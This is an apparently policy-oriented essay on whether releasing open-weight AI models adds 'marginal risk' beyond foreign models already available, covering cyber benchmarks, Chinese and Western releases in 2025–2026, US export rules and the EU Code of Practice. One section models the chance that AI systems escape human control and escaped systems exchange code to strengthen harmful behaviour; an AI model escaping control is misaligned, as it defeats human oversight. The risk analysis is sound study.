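The release adds 405 dangerous replies a week, although the new model is no more capable than one that anyone could already download. Only the 4 million people who came from the Chinese model are replacing one comparable model with another. The hosted service is safer because its owner can redirect a sensitive conversation to a safer model, as OpenAI does, and can correct a fault for all its users. OpenAI estimates that its recent changes reduced unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide by 65 per cent. With open weights, a correction reaches users only if whoever runs the app installs it.

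The example leaves out the good a chatbot may do. OpenAI's figure counts people who show signs of distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed, and some of the 3 million newcomers might get support they would otherwise have lacked. The release could still be good for users overall, but its developer would have to show that by weighing the benefits against the harm, because matching the Chinese model does not remove the harm.

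### Two systems that can each fail

Williams and colleagues think total risk is even less likely to stay the same if the danger is an AI system escaping human control, because no attacker has to choose between the models. In their example, two systems each carry a 1 per cent chance of escaping, and adding the second could double the probability of an escape.

If two systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. If the systems always fail together, the chance stays at 1 per cent. More generally, if each system has a chance p of failing, and the second has a chance q of failing when the first does, the chance of at least one failure is 2p − pq. With p at 1 per cent and q at one-half, this is 1.5 per cent.

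The two serious failures are probably not independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If the same correlation applied to the two failures, the chance of at least one would be about 1.2 per cent. The exact correlation is unlikely to carry over from forecasting to loss of control, but developers use similar methods, so some overlap seems likely.

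However, overlap makes it more likely that both systems fail. The chance is 0.01 per cent under independence and 0.5 per cent, fifty times higher, if q is one-half. Williams and colleagues worry about both failing in particular, because escaped systems might exchange code or strengthen each other's harmful behaviour.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than hosted release. This compares two ways of releasing a model, and an additional model can add a chance of failure under either. How much it adds depends on what causes failures. If the cause is a rare flaw from training, a second model adds another chance that such a flaw exists. If the number of failures depends instead on hours of use, and the new model takes over half of the old one's work, the total may hardly change.

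### Whether others' conduct is an excuse

Some people object to judging a release by its marginal risk, even where a second model adds little. Krueger's example of a laboratory with a 1 per cent monthly chance of starting a pandemic is meant to show that a neighbour's carelessness does not excuse one's own. But the marginal risk in this example is large. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and two independent ones have a 21.4 per cent chance. The second laboratory adds 10 percentage points, so it would also fail a marginal test.

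The laboratory analogy therefore fits accidents well but not misuse. For misuse, releasing another comparable model is closer to selling a crowbar to a burglar who already owns one. Many people would still disapprove of the sale, but it would be hard to argue that it caused the burglary.

Krueger grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an excuse, but would be surprised if most people accepted it for putting everyone's lives at risk. Williams and colleagues note that people make a similar argument in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more fairly low, whereas work on a new pathogen is harder to justify. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and frontier AI is not. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor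 had caused more deaths.

One reader of Krueger's post objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI by its small marginal risk, and that developers build it because they think they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that the post criticised the concept's growing role in policy, not particular people's motives. The reader's point still matters for open weights, because a developer can defend a release by arguing that it will do more good than harm. Greenblatt's tentative support for gpt-oss, which included an estimate of the deaths, was a defence of this kind.

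Another reader calculated that a third developer would raise the chance of catastrophe from 86.4 to 89.3 per cent. On the same assumptions, the first developer adds 72 percentage points, the second 14.4 and the third only 2.9. The third adds so little because the first two have already made catastrophe very likely. A rule that permits any small addition would therefore be most lenient when the total risk is highest. Krueger replied that with risks this high, even the first developer should not want to start, so the main difficulty may be coordination rather than conflicting interests.

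Courts face a similar puzzle when a worker develops cancer after exposure to asbestos at five mines. Under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without their conduct. No mine operator would be liable, because exposure at the other four mines was enough to cause the illness. Each mine's marginal contribution counts as zero, even though the mines together caused the cancer. Some legal systems drop the test when several parties contributed, and hold each of them liable. Williams and colleagues see a real risk that AI companies could face the same treatment, for example if several models helped to produce intimate images of one person. They do not offer a full legal analysis.

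The asbestos case differs from a foreign open-weight release because the worker would have stayed healthy if all five operators had taken care, whereas the Chinese model will still be available even if every Western developer now withholds its weights. The asbestos argument is therefore weaker against a company that matches an existing release than against companies that publish at the same time or justify their plans by each other's future releases.

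Proof would also be harder. The worker knows which mines to sue, but many people harmed with an AI model would never learn which model was involved. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot trace how people use downloaded weights, and that users can remove the marks that identify AI-generated content. The threat of liability may therefore restrain open releases less than hosted services.

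### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 is most convincing for attacks by skilled and well-funded groups, if both models are open, cost about the same to run and are good at the same things. It is doubtful for novices, who may not know about the existing model or be able to run it. It generally fails for accidents and mass-produced sexual images, because more use leads to more victims. It also fails for loss of control, unless the two models' failures overlap almost completely or the new model replaces the old one.

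This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, which used Chinese models as a baseline in biology. The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, and the substitution argument is weaker for them than for professional hackers, who can find and run the best open-weight model themselves.

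## Chinese and Western open releases from August 2025 to December 2026

Between August 2025 and December 2026, the dangerous capabilities of open-weight models increased quickly, mostly because of releases by Chinese companies. So foreign developers did keep publishing more capable models, as premise 3 requires. There is much less evidence that Western companies published more dangerous models in response.

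### How far open weights are behind

Researchers usually measure the capability of open-weight models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same level. In July 2026 AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used few networks and because a model can get stuck there through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

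The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber and level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. The research group Epoch AI examined Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found it the strongest open-weight model in cyber.

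Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag behind closed models in general ability of around three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the average for the first months of 2026. The latest figures come from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo with earlier closed models.

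| Measured by | When | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Average since January | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
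| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Ergo | General | 177 days |

The testers in the cyber rows used different tasks and may have counted from different dates, so their results don't establish that the gap narrowed and then widened again. A lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

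For the argument about release limits, how capable open-weight models are matters more than how far they lag behind closed ones. If open models stay six months behind, they improve just as fast as closed models. The limit could rise rapidly even if the lag grew.

### How fast the level rose

The clearest record of a rising level in a dangerous area comes from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent and Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, 32 per cent. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, which Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) launched in August. In June, a pure follower that used this test to measure danger could have published a model scoring 24 per cent.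 Once the GLM-5.3 weights were out, it could have published one scoring 54 per cent.

Z.AI may have run the test differently from the two governments, so the size of the last step is uncertain. But the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent. If Z.AI's figure is roughly comparable with CAISI's, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's score within about four months.

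By then, the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 per cent on the same test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was also weaker than its score suggests at the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. It achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on about 20. On a 32-step simulated break-in, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

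Open-weight models also became much cheaper than the closed models they had caught up with, which a lag measured in months does not capture. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with Opus 4.5, at least on the easier tasks.

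People disagree about how much harm the rise has done. Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had changed since. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. A few weeks later, after a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software known as "Black October", he revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change forced on the whole software industry.

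Other evidence supports those doubts. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. But no one can tell from a newly disclosed flaw whether an open or a closed model helped to find it, and defenders search for flaws with the same tools. Black October is therefore weak evidence about open weights in particular.

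The developers who raised the level in 2026 resembled the leapfroggers in the small model, except that both were Chinese. Z.AI published GLM-5.2, Moonshot passed it with Kimi K3, Z.AI replied with GLM-5.3, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro. There is no sign that either company based its releases on how much danger the other had already made available. Ordinary competition between two companies that publish weights would produce the same sequence.

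### Who measures the baseline

A relative rule works only if somebody measures the foreign models promptly. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the hosted launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Western developers therefore had an official figure for part of the new baseline before anyone could download the model.

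This was faster than usual. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, writing in Just Security, calls American testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

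The official figures probably understate slightly what an attacker could do, because AISI did not tune the open models for best performance and CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed. A developer that uses these figures as its baseline would therefore be a little too strict with itself. Taking the highest of several noisy scores leads to the opposite error.

### Western releases since gpt-oss

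Meta published Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model for people to run on their own machines. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters and is meant for programming and other long tasks.

When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo, it published results on 12 tests for open and closed models. Readers can use these results to compare several Western models with the leading Chinese models as of December, although some of the Western models came out earlier.

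| Western model | Date | Leading Chinese open models | Which was stronger | Published comparison of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking, Kimi K2 | gpt-oss on laboratory troubleshooting, with little between them on most other biology tests | Biology, against all three |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 10 August 2026 | Kimi K3 | No direct comparison known | None known |
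| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | By December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | Both Chinese models on all 12 tests | None known |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, France) | By December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | Kimi on all 12 tests, GLM on 11 | None known |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 | Kimi on 8 tests, Ergo on 4; Ergo ahead of GLM on 11 | None known |

gpt-oss is the only model in the table whose developer is known to have told the public how its dangerous abilities compared with those of Chinese models. Amazon's 12 tests cover coding, science and professional work. Despite their entries in the last column, Meta, Mistral and Amazon may still have tested for dangers, since a company can test whether its model helps with weapons or hacking without publishing the result.

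The later releases are therefore poor evidence for the ratchet. To show that a Chinese model had raised the limit for Ergo, we would need to know that Amazon compared the two models' dangerous abilities and that the comparison affected its decision to release Ergo.

### Whether Ergo was ahead depends on the test

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's Ergo on eight of nine public tests, while Ergo won all three tests that Amazon had built. Some of Kimi's leads were wide, such as 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2. On programming tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) gives scores of 47 for Kimi and 38 for Ergo on a general index from Artificial Analysis.

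Amazon considers its own tasks the most objective measure because it kept their data out of training. It may be right, but the tasks reflect the work Amazon needs done, and Amazon may have trained Ergo to be good at that kind of work.

Public tests may also be unreliable, since developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Z.AI claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI programming test. An undated analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were about eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones.

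If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a developer that estimates the foreign baseline from public scores will set it too high and allow itself to publish too much. Suppose Amazon had applied a relative rule to the scores above, as if they measured danger. On the general index, Ergo is 9 points below the baseline, so it would pass even with d = 0. On Amazon's programming tasks, it is 6.8 points above the baseline and would pass only if d were at least that large. Amazon has an obvious reason to show customers the programming result, which puts Ergo ahead, but a company that wanted to reassure a safety reviewer would have an equally obvious reason to choose the general index.

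KIberblick notes that Amazon did not compare Ergo with DeepSeek. Leaving out a strong rival makes a model look better in a ranking, but it makes the model look more dangerous in a relative safety test because it lowers the baseline. The rivals a company chooses for marketing are therefore not necessarily too lenient a baseline for a safety decision.

Price made little difference in this case. Ergo cost $1.41 per task on Amazon's programming test and Kimi $1.58, so the same money would buy about 12 per cent more attempts with Ergo. Ergo took 14 minutes per task and Kimi 22, which could matter to an attacker who has to act before a flaw is fixed.

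### The American frontier as a Chinese baseline

American companies compare their open models with Chinese ones. On the Chinese side, the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues bases precautions on how a release compares with the best closed models, most of which are American. For example, a model that exceeds the closed frontier needs an outside audit, while one well below it needs only a simplified evaluation and self-regulation.

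Under this approach, a new American closed model can reduce the precautions for a Chinese open one. On Raschka's index, an open model scoring 337 would have matched the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, at the start of September 2026. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, so the same open model would have been 31 points behind. The framework does not put a number on "well below", but if the gap were large enough, the developer could move to lighter testing even though its own model had not changed.

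American companies improve their closed models mainly to sell them, and would do so whether or not anyone published weights. Chinese open models follow some months later, and a Western company with a relative rule may then publish at the Chinese level. Each side may treat the other's latest model as a reason to be less cautious, which is a concern, but the process is not fully circular. It starts with closed American models, which a rule about open weights does not cover.

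A feedback loop could form if open models also led companies that host their own models to relax their restrictions. Uren (2026) applies this reasoning to closed models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agreed with what he took to be the view of the security agencies of the US, Britain and three allies, that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. If such reasoning led Anthropic to loosen access to Mythos, Mythos would become easier to copy, and the next open model might improve faster. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

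Tse and colleagues use their sliding scale only to decide how much testing a release needs. Permission to publish depends on their separate, lower thresholds for open weights, so a model that crosses a red line stays unpublished until the developer has re-evaluated it, even if it is far behind the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues think that outsiders who find and report threats may, over time, make it safe to raise these thresholds.

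GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that a Chinese developer will hold back weights at all. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI is not disinterested, since it published the framework with Z.AI three months later.

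The delay was also short. Z.AI launched the model in mid-August, and judging by Lambert's account, the weights were out by about mid-September. A month helps defenders who are vetted partners, and Z.AI's partners had by then confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. For everyone else, it adds little to the four to seven months that AISI believes are available to prepare. Z.AI had also announced request screening and monitoring, but only the model's refusal training came with the weights.

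### Do Western models help to build the next Chinese one?

Mowshowitz objected to gpt-oss mainly because he expected Chinese developers to learn from it. A Chinese company can pay for a hosted Western model and train on its answers, which is called distillation, or it can download open weights and study or imitate them. Downloaded weights are more convenient because the provider cannot cut off access, and they reveal the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Muse Glimmer shows that distillation can produce a useful small model, but Meta was distilling its own model and needed no one else's permission.

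The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at writing cyberattacks. This could be because American companies block much of that work on their hosted models, leaving few good answers to copy. A model built partly by distillation would be closer to the frontier in ordinary tasks than in hacking. The 95-day lag that Raschka reports for Kimi K3 at its release fits that account, as does the longer cyber lag that Lee and Barry found for GLM-5.3.

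But CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 do not fit this explanation, because that model was further behind overall than in cyber. Moonshot may also have put less effort into its models' hacking ability than American companies did. GLM-5.3 soon closed much of the gap, so a shortage of copied answers was at most a temporary obstacle for Z.AI.

The evidence is weaker still for learning from open weights. A developer gains most by imitating a model that is better than its own, and for most of 2026 the best Western open models were worse than the Chinese ones. Ergo may be an exception in a few areas, such as very long tasks, where it scored 20.5 on Amazon's test and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13.1. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 on the same test, so a company that wanted to copy this skill would do better to buy Anthropic's answers, if it could get enough of them. A sharp improvement at long tasks in the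 next Kimi model would not show that Moonshot had learned from Ergo.

If Chinese developers drew on Western models in 2026, they therefore probably drew more on hosted models than on published weights. gpt-oss may have been an exception, because it was unusually capable for its size when released. No published comparison shows how much Chinese developers took from it.

### Other reasons for Western releases

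Amazon gave a commercial reason for Ergo, writing that customers want control over their AI, whether by running a model on their own hardware or by adapting it with their own data. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips. A company that sells computing can profit from a free model if people run it on its machines. Muse Glimmer's main attractions were likewise privacy and low cost.

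American policy also favours open releases. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended encouraging open-source and open-weight models, partly so that the world would not come to depend on foreign ones. OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks later, too soon for the plan to have prompted the work on it, but government support makes later open models easier to publish.

Under both explanations, Chinese releases can still cause Western ones. If businesses can download Kimi for free, an American company may have to offer something similar to win them as customers, and a government may want it to. We would therefore expect competition alone to produce Western releases soon after Chinese ones, even if nobody at the companies consulted a rule about marginal risk.

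There is also a reason to doubt that safety limits were what held Western companies back. On 3 December the best Chinese open model stood at 337 on Raschka's index and the best American one, Ergo, at 323. A pure follower could have published anything up to 337. Anthropic had had a hosted model at that level for 93 days and did not publish it, and neither did any other American company with a model that strong. Companies that leave room unused would not necessarily publish more if they were given more room. (The index measures general ability, so the room could have been smaller in biology or cyber.)

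Earlier history is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese releases have been the main reason for Western openness. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when Meta published it in 2024, before the strongest downloadable models were mostly Chinese. Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release.

Ergo is further behind the closed models of its day than Llama 3.1 was, but it is far more capable. The wider gap does not refute the ratchet, which concerns the level of permitted danger. A Western company might have refused to publish a model like Ergo if no comparable Chinese weights had existed.

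### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a finished model that a company held back on safety grounds and then published unchanged after a stronger Chinese model appeared. Competition could explain the timing, but not why the company first objected on safety grounds and then dropped the objection. Outsiders could recognise such a case only if the company recorded its first decision and later disclosed it.

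Comparing subject areas would also help identify developers' reasons. Developers gain commercially from models that are good at coding and office work, but gain little from models that know about dangerous pathogens. If a Chinese open model made a large advance in biology and none in coding, and Western developers then stopped removing hazardous biology from the training data of their open models, that would suggest they had changed their view of the danger rather than responded to the market. The evidence would be stronger if the filtering had few drawbacks for them.

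A halt in Chinese releases would be another test. If a relative rule were the main constraint, Western open models would reach the last Chinese level and then slow down sharply, advancing by no more than d at a time. If the explanation were purely commercial, they could pass that level in a single large step, but they might also slow down for lack of competition. The models' dangerous abilities would therefore be more informative than the number of releases.

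The simplest evidence would come from a developer that stated its threshold before testing, reported how its model and the Chinese model scored on the same dangerous-capability tests, and said what it would have decided if the Chinese model had not existed. OpenAI supplied part of this for gpt-oss, but did not give its exact thresholds or say what it would have decided if there had been no Chinese model.

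No Western developer is known to have justified publishing a model above its own fixed cap by citing a foreign one. OpenAI's reasoning for releasing gpt-oss came closest, but the company judged the model to be below High capability. OpenAI must publicly announce any use of its marginal-risk clause, and no such announcement is known.

For some other companies, the lack of a known case is weaker evidence. If Amazon counts Kimi K3.1 Pro among the "existing tools" in its framework, Ergo could be as dangerous as Kimi and still be within Amazon's cap, and outsiders would have seen nothing unusual.

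## Laws and safety rules tied to what is already available

Governments have also written limits that move with what is already available. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tied an export control on closed AI models to the best open-weight model in the world. The control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally did so in November 2026. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody saw the limit move in practice, but the text is precise enough to work out what would have happened.

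### Published weights needed no licence

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. With some exceptions, exporters could expect approval for 18 allied countries and refusal elsewhere. Foreign customers could still use the models through a chatbot or a programming interface.

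Published weights needed no licence, partly because US export regulations do not cover published technology, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. The bureau would normally have refused to let an American developer send the weights of a large closed model to a single Brazilian company, but the developer could have published the same weights worldwide without asking.

The bureau also defended this choice on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep monitoring them. The rule therefore set no cap on open release, though the government might add one later.

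### How a foreign release would have shrunk the control

The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open model. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that anyone with harmful aims would have no incentive to steal such a model, because they could freely download a stronger one. This applies premise 1 to theft, and Google DeepMind later reasoned similarly about its own security.

In its explanation, the bureau wrote of models that were "less powerful" than the best open one. The binding text used training operations instead, and an exporter would have had to apply it in three steps:

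1. Find the most advanced published model, according to a combination of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The text did not mention the published model's nationality, so a Chinese release would have counted as much as an American one. Suppose American companies have five closed models, trained with 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 20 units of computing, where one unit is 10^26 operations.

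| Event | Units needed to match the best published model | Closed models still under control |
|---|---|---|
| The rule takes effect | Less than 1 | 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 20 |
| A foreign developer publishes a much stronger model | 3 | 4, 8 and 20 |
| A foreign developer publishes an even stronger one | 10 | 20 |
| Published training methods become twice as efficient | Still 10 | 20 |

Two foreign releases would have freed four of the five models from the control, although none of the four had changed. The bureau had chosen the 10^26 threshold partly because it expected models of that size to make dangerous activities significantly easier, and they would still have done so after the foreign releases. American companies would presumably have kept training larger models, so the control would still have covered some models, but only the largest.

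The last row of the table shows how the law would have let the threshold rise but not fall. Better methods would cut the computing needed to match the foreign model from 10 units to 5, which should bring the 8-unit model back under the controls. But the text provided that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that exporters could rely on it. This would have extended the exemption beyond its justification, because a company that used the better methods to train a new 8-unit model would still need no licence, even though the model would probably be stronger than the foreign one and therefore worth stealing.

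However, a foreign model trained with little compute might not have expanded the exemption. The rule's technical notes estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-eighth of the threshold. If its developer published the training method, matching the model would take no more operations than that, so its release would exempt no closed model above the threshold, even if it outperformed all of them. If the developer published the weights but kept the method secret, matching the model with published methods might take far more operations, and the exemption could grow.

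The rule also had something like the tolerance d in the small model. A company could train a published model further and keep the result private without coming under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number in step 2, whichever was higher. With that number at 10 units, the company could add 2.5 units. This limit would have grown with every release that raised the number.

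ArentFox Schiff described the effect as letting the scale "float upwards" with published models. The bureau probably saw this as a strength, because it expected foreign developers to keep releasing more powerful models and thought that controls on anything behind the frontier would be ineffective. Letting the scale rise makes sense for a rule meant to protect a lead, since the lead is gone once a foreign model has caught up, but it would make much less sense for a rule meant to keep total danger below a fixed level.

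### Foreign availability in export law

The idea that a control is pointless if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere is much older than AI. US export law calls this foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Criteria* (1996) sets out four things that the evidence must establish about the foreign item:

- It is available in fact.
- It comes from a source outside the United States.
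- It is available in sufficient quantity.
- Its quality is comparable.

Congress set these criteria, so the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot drop any of them. A company or an advisory committee can submit a claim of foreign availability. Its evidence has to be fairly broad, because the bureau's *Evidence of Foreign Availability* says that a single example from its list is usually not enough to meet a criterion.

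The Bureau of Industry and Security then gathers its own data, takes advice from the Departments of Defense and State, other agencies and industry, and makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides. According to the bureau, if the Secretary finds that the item is available abroad, the Secretary lifts the national security control or approves the licence. Even then, the government can refuse for foreign policy reasons, and the President can use a National Security Override to keep the control.

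An open-weight model would meet three of the criteria almost automatically, because anyone can check that the download works, the developer's address shows where it comes from, and copies are unlimited. The dispute would be about comparable quality, and specifically about which tests to use. For machine tools or chips, an official might have to find out whether a foreign factory can deliver.

The procedure probably would not have applied to AI models anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* covers items only to the extent that the government controls them for national security, and the AI Diffusion Rule controlled weights for regional stability and anti-terrorism instead. The rule's exemption for weaker closed models was therefore separate from the procedure and more automatic. It had no presidential override of its own, and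 an exporter could classify its own model using guidance from the bureau or published opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

Encryption controls offer a precedent for ignoring foreign availability altogether. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (2001) excludes encryption items formerly on the Munitions List, the government's list of military goods. Encryption software is as easy to copy as model weights, so foreign versions would often have been easy to find, but the government could decide not to count them. Regulators could likewise reject premise 2 by writing an open-weight rule that leaves foreign models out of the baseline.

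A company that applies a clause about rivals in its own safety framework has fewer checks on its judgement than export law provides. The company usually tests the rival's model, decides what counts as comparable and benefits from the answer. Export law divides those jobs between a claimant with an interest in the result, a bureau that has to look at evidence from others, and a Secretary who decides. This public procedure is not neutral either, since a government may want its companies to sell more abroad, and it is likely to be slow. Leading Chinese releases come months apart, so an assessment could be out of date by the time the Secretary reads it.

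Governments can control closed models much more abruptly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. No order could have switched off weights that were already published. Khawam thinks export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

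Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and also requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. If the licence requirement slows the training of Chinese models, it also slows the rise in the baseline of what is already available, but it does not affect models that have already been released.

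### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has an exemption much like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

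In Commitment 6, signatories promise to protect a model's weights against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so on this wording a comparable open model is not enough. The duty also ends if the company publishes the weights itself.

The AI Diffusion Rule specified a combination of benchmarks, but the Code doesn't say whether an "inferior" model must be worse overall or in every dangerous area. Suppose a closed model had the same scores as Amazon's Ergo, which trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on most of Amazon's tests but leads on four. Its developer could call it inferior and save the cost of strong security, while the regulator could cite the four tests to disagree. It would be more cautious to compare the models separately in each area, such as biology or cyber, because a thief might want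 the one ability in which the closed model is ahead.

The Code has no equivalent exemption for safety measures such as refusals and monitoring. Commitment 5 requires measures that keep systemic risk acceptable, taking into account how the company releases the model and whether attackers could undo the measures by retraining. This should make an open release harder to justify than a hosted one. But companies largely define their own acceptable level of risk, and the Code does not clearly say whether they may consider models that are already downloadable when they do so. If they may, a foreign release could indirectly loosen the safety requirements. Otherwise, a company could be free to leave its weights poorly guarded but still have to run filters on the hosted version.

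Rules could reasonably treat open-weight releases and hosted services differently, because filters on a hosted service also protect its ordinary users, who don't become safer when someone else publishes a stronger model.

### GAMAB

European railway engineers use a moving baseline that works in the opposite direction, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As worded in the European railway standard EN 50126, a new guided transport system must offer a level of risk globally at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. "Globally" means that the comparison is of total risk, so a designer may accept slightly more of one risk, such as falls on the platform, in return for less of another, such as collisions.

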